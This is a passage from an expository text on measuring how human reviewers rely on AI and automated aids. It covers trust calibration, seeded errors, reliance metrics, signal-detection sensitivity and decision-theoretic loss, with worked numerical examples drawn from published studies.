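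The lowest level in that experiment was 70 percent because an earlier analysis had found that using a less reliable aid may make performance worse. This leaves out the range in which a sensible user would stop relying on the aid. *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024) tested lower levels. Participants identified the dominant colour in a display, with a recommendation from an aid whose reliability changed over 300 trials. In one group it fell from 100 to 50 percent, and in another it rose from 50 to 100 percent. Trust in the falling group started high and declined, as it should have. Trust in the rising group also declined, even though the aid was improving. In a second experiment, the aid's reliability rose from 70 to 100 percent, and trust increased.

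Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to restore after someone has used a poor system. If that holds outside the laboratory, people who gave up on an early AI assistant may still be acting on an opinion that was once correct. Experimenters should therefore test both increases and decreases in reliability. If a study had only lowered reliability, trust would have fallen with it, and the experimenters might have overestimated the participants' resolution.

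Lee and See report that some people adjust their trust substantially as an aid's capability changes, while others adjust it relatively little. The people who adjust most are not always the sceptics. In one experiment they cite, participants who had scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4 percent of the failures of an aid with constant reliability, against 18.7 percent for those who had scored low. In *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), 225 people searched 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons with an aid of varying reliability, and those who expected automation to be trustworthy were also more sensitive to changes in both directions. The difference disappeared when the experimenters manipulated what people believed caused the aid's errors. A questionnaire about general attitudes to machines is therefore a poor way to find reviewers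 who accept things blindly.

### Learning the reliability or being told it

In most of these experiments, participants had to learn how reliable the aid was by using it. In an office, someone may tell people how reliable it is. Chen, Xiong and colleagues designed a study to compare both ways of learning in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*. Participants decide whether to go ahead after a program warns them of a phishing attempt, and they learn how often the warnings are right either from experience or from a description. The researchers compare participants' trust in the warnings, how often they comply, and the quality of their decisions.

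People probably respond differently to a reliability figure they are told than to reliability they learn from experience. In gambling experiments, people who read the odds tend to give rare outcomes too much weight, while people who learn the odds by trying the gamble tend to give them too little. This is partly because small samples often contain no rare outcomes. If a system is right 98 percent of the time, a user who has checked 20 outputs has a 67 percent chance of having seen no errors. To a user who has seen none, the system looks perfect and the 2 percent error rate in the manual seems unimportant. An experimenter can find out which kind of evidence participants act on by telling some of them the reliability and letting others discover it. Telling participants one figure and running the system at another reveals more, because it shows whether experience can override the stated figure.

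Many users of AI models have neither a stated reliability figure nor a tally of right and wrong answers, and judge each answer by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2024) tested how accurate such judgments are. Participants read a model's answers and explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers then compared these estimates with the model's own confidence in its answers.

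Their measure was *expected calibration error*. To calculate it, one groups the judgments by stated confidence and finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of answers that were right. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size, and a perfect score is zero. Suppose someone gives 60 answers a 90 percent chance of being right, and 70 percent of them are. They give another 40 answers a 60 percent chance, and 55 percent are right. The gaps are 20 and 5 points, so the error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5, or 14 points.

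The error was much larger for people's confidence than for the models' own, across models and for both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. Much of the error came from people giving high scores even to answers that were much less likely to be right. Steyvers and colleagues also found that longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate.

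People may not always err in this direction. Those who give high scores to almost everything will overestimate a weak model but might be about right for a strong one, without having become better judges. Because models have changed so much since the study, its lasting result is the gap between what the models' own confidence showed about an answer and what readers could tell from the explanation. Measuring today's users would require repeating the comparison with several current models of different reliability.

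### Testing reviewers who cannot judge single outputs

Varying the reliability also makes it possible to test people who cannot tell whether any particular output is right. Suppose a reviewer cannot check a system's answers but can, without penalty, pass a case to a colleague who gets such cases right 75 percent of the time. The reviewer should accept everything while the system is right more than 75 percent of the time, and pass everything on when it is right less often. The experimenter runs the system at 95, 85, 65 and 55 percent. A reviewer who accepts blindly will accept at all four levels, while one who responds to evidence will accept at the first two and stop somewhere after the drop to 65. This applies the second test of blind acceptance, whether the reviewer would have relied on the system less if it had been worse.

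The test is fair only if the reviewer has some evidence of the change. Without feedback or a published error rate, someone who can't judge the answers can't tell a system that has fallen to 65 percent from one at 95 percent, so continuing to accept its answers proves nothing about the reviewer. Feedback on a sample of finished cases is enough. The chance of three or more errors in ten cases is about 1 percent when the system is right 95 percent of the time, and about 74 percent when it is right 65 percent of the time. A reviewer who sees the results of ten cases after the drop therefore has a good chance of noticing it, and one who sees thirty should notice.

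If the system's reliability drops only from 95 to 85 percent, it is still better than the colleague, so a reviewer who knows about the drop and one who doesn't will both keep accepting its answers. To distinguish them, the experimenter can ask both to estimate the system's reliability at each level, or can offer a better colleague, which raises the reliability below which the reviewer should switch.

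The time that help takes also moves that point. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) bases its model of trust on an experiment in which people searched an aerial image for a red circle and could choose between two helpers. An automated assistant pointed to a location at once but was right only 70 percent of the time. A human commander was always right but took five seconds. If a correct pointer cut the search to 2 seconds and a wrong one led to a search of 14 seconds, using the assistant would take an average of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 14, or 5.6 seconds. Using the commander would take 7 seconds, 5 for the answer and 2 for the search, so people would be right to rely on the less accurate assistant. If the assistant's reliability fell below about 58 percent, the commander would be faster. An experimenter who had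 not worked out this threshold could easily mistake sensible reliance for overreliance.

The order in which errors arrive also affects what people expect of the aid. In the model of memory that Lebiere and colleagues use, an experience with the aid from *t* trials ago contributes *t* to the power of −*d* to the strength of that memory, where *d* sets how quickly it fades. With *d* at 0.5, a common value, an error from 25 trials ago contributes a fifth as much as one from the last trial. Someone who has just seen three errors in a row should therefore expect worse of the aid than someone who saw the same three errors an hour ago, although its overall reliability is the same. Varying the order between participants keeps researchers from mistaking this effect for a difference in judgment.

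People who stop using a system may also stop learning about it. A reviewer who has switched to the colleague will not find out that the system has recovered unless the experimenter keeps showing its results. Not switching back is evidence of a fixed opinion only if the reviewer could see that the system had improved.

### Planting errors in real work

A hospital or law firm can plant a few errors in the work its reviewers check and count how many they catch, even though it can't make its system worse on purpose to test reviewers. Planted, or *seeded*, errors are useful because the tester knows exactly where they are. Someone needs to keep a list of them, remove them before anyone acts on the document, and stop each case that a reviewer wrongly approves.

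The most familiar version is used in airport security. Real weapons in luggage are so rare that a screener's record with them is almost useless for measuring performance, so many X-ray machines use *threat image projection*. The software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, a message says the threat was fictional, and if the screener clears the bag, a message says they missed it. Over some months of ordinary work, the machine collects a detection rate for each screener and for each type of threat.

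Projection depends on the images looking real, and planted errors in text must look real too. If an editor changes one figure in a report but leaves the old figure in a chart two pages later, the reviewer may notice the inconsistency without checking the figure. Screeners who have seen a small library of threats many times may recognise the pictures. Both will score better on planted items than on real ones. Testers can instead reuse mistakes that the system really made, but this collection will include only mistakes that somebody caught. The missing ones are probably the hardest to catch. To find some of them, the organisation has to redo a random sample of finished work from scratch.

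### Why people miss rare errors more often

How often to plant errors is harder to decide, because the rate affects what share of them people miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half of the pictures they searched contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did.

Some of this is impatience, because people who almost never find anything learn to stop looking sooner and get used to pressing the "clear" button. Attention also tends to fade over a long watch. But some of it would happen to a careful reviewer too. Suppose a document contains an oddity that is five times as common in documents with an error as in those without. If half of all documents contain an error, the chance that this one does is 83 percent, and the reviewer should send it back. If only one document in a hundred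 contains an error, the chance is just under 5 percent, and the same evidence justifies letting the document through unless a missed error is about twenty times as bad as a false alarm. People who raise their standard of evidence when errors are rare will miss more of them and raise fewer false alarms, without becoming any worse at telling good documents from bad.

The effect is large in professionals as well. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital screening service, slowly enough over nine months that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same cases in a single session, where half the mammograms showed cancer, and missed 12 percent. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, since the later readers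 also knew they were in a study.

Experiments on AI advice often make the system wrong in a large share of cases, because experimenters want to study errors and rare ones take too long to collect. If reviewers in such an experiment miss 12 percent of errors, the share missed at work, where errors are rarer, could easily be more than twice that.

Planting errors in real work has the same problem. Suppose one output in 1,000 is wrong and the organisation plants an error in one output in 50. About 20 of every 21 errors that reviewers meet are then planted, so the measured detection rate applies to work in which errors are about 20 times as common as they really are. Planting at the natural rate would avoid this, but a reviewer who handles 60 outputs a day would need more than 300 working days to meet 20 planted errors. The organisation can instead plant at two different rates and compare the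 detection rates to estimate roughly how much worse reviewers would do if errors were rarer still. It may also decide to keep the higher rate permanently, because reviewers who occasionally find errors keep looking. Planting is then part of the normal work, and the measured rate is accurate only while it continues.

Other features of the laboratory can make people check a system better or worse than they would at work. Participants who know they are being tested look harder than usual, and those who hear after every trial whether they were right have better evidence about the system than most employees get. But many participants are new to the task, have little at stake and have used the system for less than an hour. An experienced lawyer may know from two years of use that a tool invents page numbers, and will check those first. Volunteers could not match that after 40 trials. A laboratory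 test can therefore underestimate how well such a reviewer catches familiar errors and still overestimate how well the same person would catch a rare one at the end of the day.

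## Scoring reliance: what each measure can and cannot separate

After preparing the cases and the answer key, an experimenter has to decide whether reviewers should answer each question before seeing the system's answer. That choice affects how the reviewers behave and limits which scores the experimenter can calculate.

### Whether the reviewer answers first

In an answer-first design, participants answer a question alone, see the system's answer and then answer again. In a single-answer design, the question and the system's answer appear together and participants answer once. Of the 22 experiments in the April 2026 review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used the answer-first design and 4 used the single-answer design, with 2 using both.

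The single-answer design doesn't show what reviewers would have said without the system. If a program reports a fracture and the radiologist agrees, the radiologist may have deferred to the program or seen the fracture independently. The same ambiguity arises when both are wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that it matters ethically whether the advice caused a person's mistake or the person would have made it anyway. Distinguishing the two requires recording the person's answer before they see the advice.

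The answer-first design cannot show how reviewers behave when nobody makes them think first. Someone who has just worked out an answer will notice at once if the system disagrees. At work, the system's draft is often on the screen before the reviewer has thought about the case. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, chose the answer-first design because paid volunteers with no interest in a task might otherwise engage so little that overreliance would look artificially high. But they admit that answering first is a form of *cognitive forcing*, a device that makes people think before they accept advice, and they expect many users of AI to skip that step. People may also defend an answer once they have given it, which would make them look more independent than they usually are.

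Fogliato and colleagues compared the two designs in an experiment where participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some participants had to make a prediction before they saw the AI's. They found no clear difference in accuracy or error rates between the groups. However, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data and found that the best scores the two groups could have reached differed. Similar accuracy therefore does not show that both groups used the advice equally well.

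An experimenter also learns less from a first answer when the participant is a novice, as in 20 of the 22 experiments, because the answer may be a guess. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Working alone, they were right about 55 percent of the time, and chance would give 50 percent.

Testers with the resources should use both designs with the same reviewers, asking for a first answer on a random half of the cases. If reviewers accept more wrong outputs on the other half, the difference is an estimate of how much giving a first answer reduces that error.

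### Agreement, switching and error rates

A second example shows what the common measures miss. Two reviewers each answer 200 questions with four options, first alone and then with a system that is right on 180 of them. Alone, the skilled reviewer is right 80 percent of the time. The guessing reviewer knows nothing about the subject and picks at random, so is right 25 percent of the time. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the system's, their first answers divide as follows.

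| | Skilled reviewer | Guessing reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer and system both right | 144 | 45 |
| Only the system right | 36 | 135 |
| Only the reviewer right | 16 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 15 |

Now suppose that both reviewers always adopt the system's answer. The next table gives the formulas for seven common measures and the reviewers' scores, which share one column because they are identical.

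| Measure | Formula | Score of both reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct final answers ÷ all answers | 90% |
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the system's ÷ all answers | 100% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the system's answer ÷ first answers that differed from it | 100% |
| Overreliance rate | Wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs | 100% |
| Underreliance rate | Correct outputs rejected ÷ all correct outputs | 0% |
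| Relative AI reliance | Switches from a wrong answer to the system's correct one ÷ all cases in which only the system was right at first | 1 |
| Relative self-reliance | Correct first answers kept against a wrong output ÷ all cases in which only the reviewer was right at first | 0 |

Accuracy is the most widely used of these measures, appearing in 16 of the 22 studies, and it mostly measures the system. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) calculate how much less a test reveals about a person as a result in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a paper on job tests that let candidates use AI. They call the success rate of someone who just submits the AI's output the *AI floor*. If the floor is *c* and a candidate's own chance of success is *P*, the task yields only 1 − *c*/*P* of the information about the candidate that it would yield if copying never worked. With a floor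 of 90 percent and a candidate who succeeds 95 percent of the time, that is about 5 percent, so an employer would need roughly twenty times as many such tasks to learn as much about the candidate.

The switch fraction improves on the agreement fraction because it excludes cases in which the reviewer would have given the system's answer anyway. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four kinds of diagnosis. Agreement with the AI was as high as 81 percent, but in the study of MRI scans, the odds that a clinician kept a wrong first answer despite correct advice were about seven times the odds that they switched to the right one. Much of the agreement in such data occurs because the clinician and the AI reached the same answer separately, rather than because the clinician followed the AI.

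The *weight of advice* is a graded version of switching for numerical estimates. It is the distance a person moves from their first guess, divided by the distance from that guess to the advice. Someone who first guesses that a jar holds 600 beans, hears 800 and settles on 700 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The measure becomes unstable when the first guess is close to the advice. One of Bo and colleagues' participants guessed 600, received the advice 544 and changed the answer to 4,480, for a weight of −69.3, though the researchers excluded such cases. Neither the switch fraction nor the weight of advice accounts for whether the advice was right.

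The overreliance and underreliance rates do take account of it, and they work well as a pair. In the earlier example, the checking reviewer had an overreliance rate of 50 percent and an underreliance rate of 2 percent, the random reviewer had rates of about 96 and 4 percent, and the accept-all reviewer had rates of 100 and zero. Either rate alone can mislead, since a reviewer can reduce overreliance to zero by rejecting everything. Experimenters often report only one. By Raees and Papangelis's count, 13 of the 22 studies measured overreliance and 8 measured underreliance.

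The term "overreliance" can also refer to different calculations. Raees and Papangelis list a second formula for it. This formula counts only the cases in which a person changed a correct first answer to a wrong one because of the advice, and divides them by all the cases in which the person and the system first disagreed. It lowers the skilled reviewer's overreliance from 100 percent to about 30 percent, and the guessing reviewer's to about 3 percent, because the guesser had few correct answers to give up. Comparing overreliance figures from two studies therefore requires checking what each one divided by.

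### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues introduced the last two measures in the table to separate reliance from coincidence. A reviewer's first answer, the system's output and the reviewer's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues discard the four in which the first answer and the output are both right or both wrong. If the reviewer and the system agree from the start and the reviewer keeps the answer, the record doesn't show whom the reviewer relied on. In the other four, either the first answer or the output is right, and the reviewer has to choose between them. In these cases, *relative AI reliance* is the share of initial mistakes that reviewers correct by following good advice, and *relative self-reliance* is the share of correct first answers that they keep despite bad advice. A reviewer who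 always chose correctly would score 1 on both. Ten of the 22 studies used this approach.

The scores describe how a reviewer settled disagreements, but they don't measure how much the reviewer could have gained by settling them better. The skilled reviewer and the guessing reviewer both scored 1 and 0. The skilled reviewer could have reached 98 percent by choosing perfectly between the two answers, because at least one of them was right in 196 of the 200 cases. Perfect choice would have taken the guesser from 180 correct answers to 185, but those five extra answers were lucky guesses, and the guesser had no way to know which five they were. The guesser had nothing usable to add to the system's 90 percent, so always deferring was the right policy by the strategy-graded standard.

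Always deferring to the system may have been right for the skilled reviewer too. In the 52 cases where the two disagreed and one was right, the system was right 36 times. A reviewer who couldn't tell which was right in a given case should have deferred every time. Only a reviewer who could tell, at least sometimes, that the system was wrong could have gained the missing 8 points.

The two scores also have to be read together, as Schemmer and colleagues' results illustrate. They recruited 200 people online to judge 16 hotel reviews each, with advice from a program. Some participants also saw an explanation, which showed the words that had influenced the program. The program was right about 86 percent of the time, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Without explanations, relative self-reliance was 72 percent, which the researchers took as a sign that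 participants could recognise wrong advice fairly well. Relative AI reliance was 30 percent.

These figures look much worse as switching rates. Participants without explanations switched to the program's answer in 30 percent of cases where switching would help and 28 percent of cases where it would hurt. They kept most of their correct answers because they usually kept their first answer, right or wrong. Participants with explanations switched in 39 and 31 percent of these cases, respectively, so they distinguished a little between good and bad advice. Their final accuracy was 56 percent, against 54 percent for those without explanations.

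Campagner and colleagues point out that each of these scores uses only some of the cases, which makes it statistically weak. In the hotel experiment, a typical participant received wrong advice on eight reviews and had first answered about half of them correctly. That leaves about four cases for measuring self-reliance, so a single decision moves the score by about 25 points. Averages over a hundred people are usable, but individual scores are nearly worthless. A more accurate system gives less wrong advice, so it leaves even fewer cases. In the 200-question example, the skilled reviewer's self-reliance score is based on 16 answers and the guesser's on 5.

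### Sensitivity and the readiness to reject

A reviewer can catch more errors by getting better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, or by rejecting more outputs overall. Signal-detection theory separates the two. It assumes that every output gives the reviewer some evidence that something is wrong, that wrong outputs give more of it on average, and that the reviewer rejects any output whose evidence exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity*, written *d'*, is the distance between the average evidence from wrong outputs and from correct ones, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those two averages.

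*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper that applies the theory to language models' decisions about when to act, gives the standard formulas. Let *H* be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects (hits), and *F* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects (false alarms). Then

*d'* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50 percent, about 1 for 84 percent and about −2.05 for 2 percent.

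The checking reviewer in the 1,000-output example caught 25 of 50 errors and rejected 19 of 950 correct outputs, so *H* is 50 percent and *F* is 2 percent. That gives a *d'* of 0 − (−2.05), or 2.05, and a criterion of about 1.03. The random reviewer rejected 4.4 percent of both the errors and the correct outputs, so *H* equals *F* and *d'* is 0. The two reviewers had the same agreement rate, but *d'* distinguishes them.

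The checking reviewer could catch more errors just by shifting their criterion, without getting any better at telling errors from correct outputs. If they became readier to reject, and rejected 10 percent of the correct outputs instead of 2 percent, the theory predicts that they would catch about 78 percent of the errors. That is 39 errors instead of 25, but also 95 wrongly rejected outputs instead of 19. A manager who looked only at errors caught would think that the reviewer had improved. When errors become rare, the reverse can happen, and a reviewer can seem to have got worse when only their criterion has changed.

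For the accept-all reviewer, *d'* is undefined. *H* and *F* are both zero. The bell curve never quite reaches zero, so *z* is minus infinity for both, and subtracting one infinity from another gives no answer. This is reasonable, because someone who never rejects anything has given no evidence about what they can tell apart.

Experimenters often avoid the infinities with the log-linear correction, which Peh and colleagues describe. It adds half a rejection to each count and one case to each total. With equal numbers of wrong and correct outputs, someone who accepts everything gets a *d'* of 0. But with 50 wrong outputs and 950 correct ones, the correction raises that person's rejection rates from zero to 1 percent for wrong outputs and 0.05 percent for correct ones. This gives a respectable *d'* of 0.94 to a reviewer who has caught nothing. It is safer to report such a reviewer as unscored,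 and then to test them on a batch in which they have to reject something.

Researchers can also use sensitivity to reinterpret results reported in other ways. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on matters from skin cancer to fake videos. When people's first answer conflicted with the AI's, they adopted its advice 34 percent of the time when it was right and rejected it 80 percent of the time when it was wrong. Taken alone, the second figure overstates how well they judged the advice, because they also rejected 66 percent of the correct advice. These rates give a *d'* of about 0.43.

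Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71 percent of cases where it was right and 53 percent of cases where it was wrong, for a *d'* of about 0.48. They were hardly better than the people who received advice at telling the AI's good answers from its bad ones, but they sided with it much more often. In 100 typical cases there were about 34 disagreements, and the AI was right in 21 of them. The people who received advice settled 17 or 18 of the 34 correctly. The tiebreakers settled about 21 correctly, the same number as someone who always sided with the AI.

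A reviewer can get a good *d'* without checking anything. The form-reading program described earlier made most of its errors on handwritten forms. A reviewer who rejects every handwritten form and accepts every typed one, all unread, catches 70 percent of the errors and rejects about 3 percent of the correct outputs. This gives a *d'* of about 2.4, higher than the checking reviewer's. The reviewer can tell good outputs from bad ones by knowing where the program tends to fail, and that knowledge is valuable. But if the program's next version reads handwriting perfectly and garbles dates, the score will fall sharply. To measure checking, an experimenter has to calculate *d'* within one kind of case, so that reviewers can't score well just by knowing which kinds are error-prone.

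The formulas also assume that the evidence varies about as much for wrong outputs as for correct ones. Suppose half of the errors in a set of legal drafts are invented cases, which the reviewer always looks up and catches, and the other half are omissions that the reviewer cannot see. With a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, this reviewer also gets a *d'* of 2.05. But the prediction that they could catch 78 percent of the errors by becoming more suspicious is wrong, because more suspicion would not reveal the omissions and would only make them reject more good drafts. As with outcome grading, a reviewer who replaces one wrong answer with another still gets full credit under *d'*.

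### How many cases a score needs

Any *d'* from a real test is an estimate, and it is less precise than people tend to expect. Its sampling variance is approximately

*H*(1 − *H*) ÷ (*n*₁ × *h*₁²) + *F*(1 − *F*) ÷ (*n*₂ × *h*₂²)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of wrong and correct cases, and *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the bell curve at *z*(*H*) and *z*(*F*). Suppose a reviewer sees 100 wrong and 100 correct outputs, catches half of the wrong ones and rejects 5 percent of the correct ones. Then *d'* is 1.64. The two terms are about 0.016 and 0.045, and the square root of their sum gives a standard error of about 0.25. The 95 percent interval therefore runs from about 1.2 to 2.1.

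Two scores from this test would have to differ by about 0.7 before chance became an unlikely explanation, whether they came from two reviewers or from one reviewer retested to see whether a skill has lasted. Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating *F* from only five false alarms. Adding 300 correct cases would lower the standard error to about 0.16, compared with 0.22 for 300 wrong ones. Correct cases are also easier to find, and adding them makes errors rarer in the test, as they are at work.

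The formula assumes that every case is independent, which is wrong when several outputs come from the same document. Peh and colleagues note that test designers treat questions about a shared text as a single unit for this reason. A reviewer who is tired when they open a contract with ten errors may miss all ten. A hundred errors spread over ten contracts therefore give a much less certain result than one error in each of a hundred contracts.

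### Measuring what a better choice would have gained

None of these scores tells an employer how much a reviewer's mistakes cost. Guo and colleagues measure reliance by its payoff. They begin with the *reliance level*, which is the probability that the final answer is the AI's, given that the AI's answer differed from the person's own. They then compare the person's average score, *B*, with three others:

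- The *rational baseline*, *R*₀, is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI and always following the person.
- The *rational benchmark*, *R*, is the best average score that anyone could get by choosing between the two answers case by case, using the information available.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark*, *R*ₘ, is the best score available to someone who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did, but who picks the best cases in which to do it.

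The gap between the benchmark and the baseline, *R* − *R*₀, is the most that combining the person and the AI could add. Guo and colleagues express a person's losses as fractions of this gap. The *reliance loss*, (*R* − *R*ₘ) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀), comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The *discrimination loss*, (*R*ₘ − *B*) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀), comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

If we assume for now that a careful reading of each question would have shown who was right, the skilled reviewer's baseline is 90 percent, the benchmark is 98 percent, and the gap is 8 points. If the reviewer always defers, there is no choice of cases to make, so the best possible score at that rate of deference is 90 percent. The reliance loss is therefore 8 ÷ 8, or 1, and the discrimination loss is 0.

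Now suppose that the reviewer defers in the right number of disagreements but picks them at random. There are 52 disagreements in which one of the two is right, and the system is right in 36. Deferring in a random 36 of the 52 gets about 25 of the system's correct answers and keeps about 5 of the reviewer's own. With the 144 cases in which both were right, that makes 174, or 87 percent, which is lower than the 90 percent the reviewer would get by always deferring. The reliance loss is now 0, because the reviewer defers as often as an ideal reviewer would, and the discrimination loss is 11 ÷ 8, or about 1.4.

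For the guessing reviewer, the baseline and the benchmark are both 90 percent, so the gap between them is zero. The two losses are fractions of that gap, so they are undefined. The method thus separates the guesser from the skilled reviewer, which none of the seven measures in the table could do.

Campagner and colleagues object that Guo and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance covers following the AI but not rejecting its wrong advice. The criticism is fair for the reliance level alone, which is only the rate at which people follow the AI. The discrimination loss addresses it, because a person who follows bad advice and ignores good advice scores worse on that measure.

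The benchmark is harder to set because it depends on what information a reviewer could have used. If every case is different, as with legal questions or hotel reviews, nobody can observe how often the AI is right on identical cases. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate two versions of the benchmark. The upper version assumes a perfect reasoner would have known each case's recorded outcome, so it would give the guesser credit for those five lucky answers. A large discrimination loss under this version may partly measure luck that no one could have used. The lower version groups similar cases and finds the best policy for each group.

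With this method, Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the American law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and the AI together did better than either did alone. Explanations raised performance when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, but brought no further improvement overall. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had led people to rely on the AI too much.

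The reanalysis also found that people followed the AI more often than they ideally would have, but the resulting drop in performance, the reliance loss, was small in every group. Most of the gap between what people achieved and what they could have achieved was discrimination loss, meaning that they accepted the AI's answer on the wrong questions. These results use the upper version of the benchmark, and Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held under the lower one. If so, a warning to trust the AI less would have done little for these participants, who needed help seeing which answers were wrong.

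In a second reanalysis, Guo and colleagues examined an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, in which the AI performed much better than the people. The benchmark was barely above the baseline, so even a perfect reasoner would have gained almost nothing from consulting the human answers. They conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together. They also found that telling people the AI's accuracy and showing them a heatmap of influential words led to similar reliance losses, but people who knew the accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss. Experimenters can calculate the baseline and estimate the benchmark from a small pilot study, which lets them check whether a design leaves enough room for improvement before spending money on the full experiment.

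### A trial of three remedies

Interpreting a trial of 400 people by Bo and colleagues depends on distinguishing relying less from relying better. Each participant answered two logic questions from the law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong. One group saw the plain advice. A second saw it with a disclaimer telling them to verify it. A third saw it with highlighting on the words with the lowest model confidence. A fourth saw an argument that did not state the answer, so they had to work it out.

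The table shows the results for the logic questions, excluding cases where the person had already agreed with the advice. The last row is calculated from the two above it.

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Unstated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Wrong advice followed | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| *d'* | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

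All three remedies reduced overreliance, so measuring only that would have made all three look successful. But people who saw highlighting, or advice that left the answer unstated, also followed less of the correct advice, although those drops could have been due to chance. Highlighting lowered the rates of following correct and incorrect advice by similar amounts, so *d'* hardly changed, and it seems to have made people warier of advice in general.

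Bo and colleagues' own summary score was the rate of following correct advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. Only the disclaimer raised it significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62 on the logic questions, and no remedy improved it on the jars. They conclude that the remedies generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. Even the disclaimer's success is doubtful. Each *d'* in the table has a standard error of roughly 0.2, so the difference between 0.26 and 0.70 is less than twice its standard error. The disclaimer's effect on the summary score had a *p*-value of 0.04, and this was one of twelve such comparisons across the two tasks.

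(The summary score has a flaw of its own. Someone who follows 2 percent of the correct advice and 1 percent of the wrong advice scores 2, which beats someone who follows 90 and 50 percent.)

Participants got 36 percent of the logic questions right alone and 46 percent with advice. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice, they would have got 62 percent right. Like the upper version of Guo and colleagues' benchmark, this figure includes some luck, because with five options a guesser is right 20 percent of the time. Participants did not seem to know when they had chosen badly. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one.

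### Outputs that are partly right

All of these measures need an output that is either right or wrong, and a moment when the reviewer accepts or rejects it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025) that ordinary work with language models often provides neither. A user might accept a model's argument and reject its recommendation, or keep the structure of a draft and rewrite the facts. Over a long conversation, the model's first suggestion may shape every later question, so the user may have no first answer that is purely their own.

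Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the model's text remains in the final version, for instance by counting edits. This is a graded version of the agreement fraction and has the same limitation. A lawyer may keep 95 percent of a good draft after reading every line, or change a third of a draft to improve its style and leave in an invented case. To score the lawyer's judgement, a tester has to divide the draft into claims that can be right or wrong, such as dates, citations and figures, and record whether the lawyer kept or changed each one. The tester can then calculate the overreliance rate and *d'* from the claims, but with a larger sampling error because claims in one draft are not independent.

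For other uses, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by its results, such as whether the user achieved their goal days or weeks later. That may be the only option for career advice or a business plan. But good advice can turn out badly, the same problem as with outcome-graded reliance, and many more cases are needed before luck averages out. Where nobody can say which parts of an output were wrong, a tester can measure how much people rely on it, but not how well they tell the correct parts from the wrong ones.

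## Reviewers who can do the task themselves: did they check?

None of these scores shows why a reviewer accepted a wrong output. A reviewer who could not have done the task alone may have been unable to see the error, but one who could have done it either failed to check properly or saw the error and deferred to the system anyway. To find out which, an experimenter needs a record of what the reviewer did before accepting the output.

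The experimenter also has to show that the reviewers could do the task, by testing them first or by giving the same case to similar people working without the system. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) did both in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*.

### One wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones

In their first experiment, 56 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When a valve or sensor failed, a warning light came on, and the student had to work out which of nine faults had occurred and order the right repair. Meanwhile, they had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared. All had trained for several hours and passed a test on how to identify each fault.

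Three groups of 14 then worked with an automated aid, and a fourth group worked without one. The first group's aid only named the fault. The second group's aid also listed the steps to take, and the third group's aid carried out those steps once the student confirmed the diagnosis. The experimenters warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check every diagnosis. Over two hours, the aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and then got the next one wrong.

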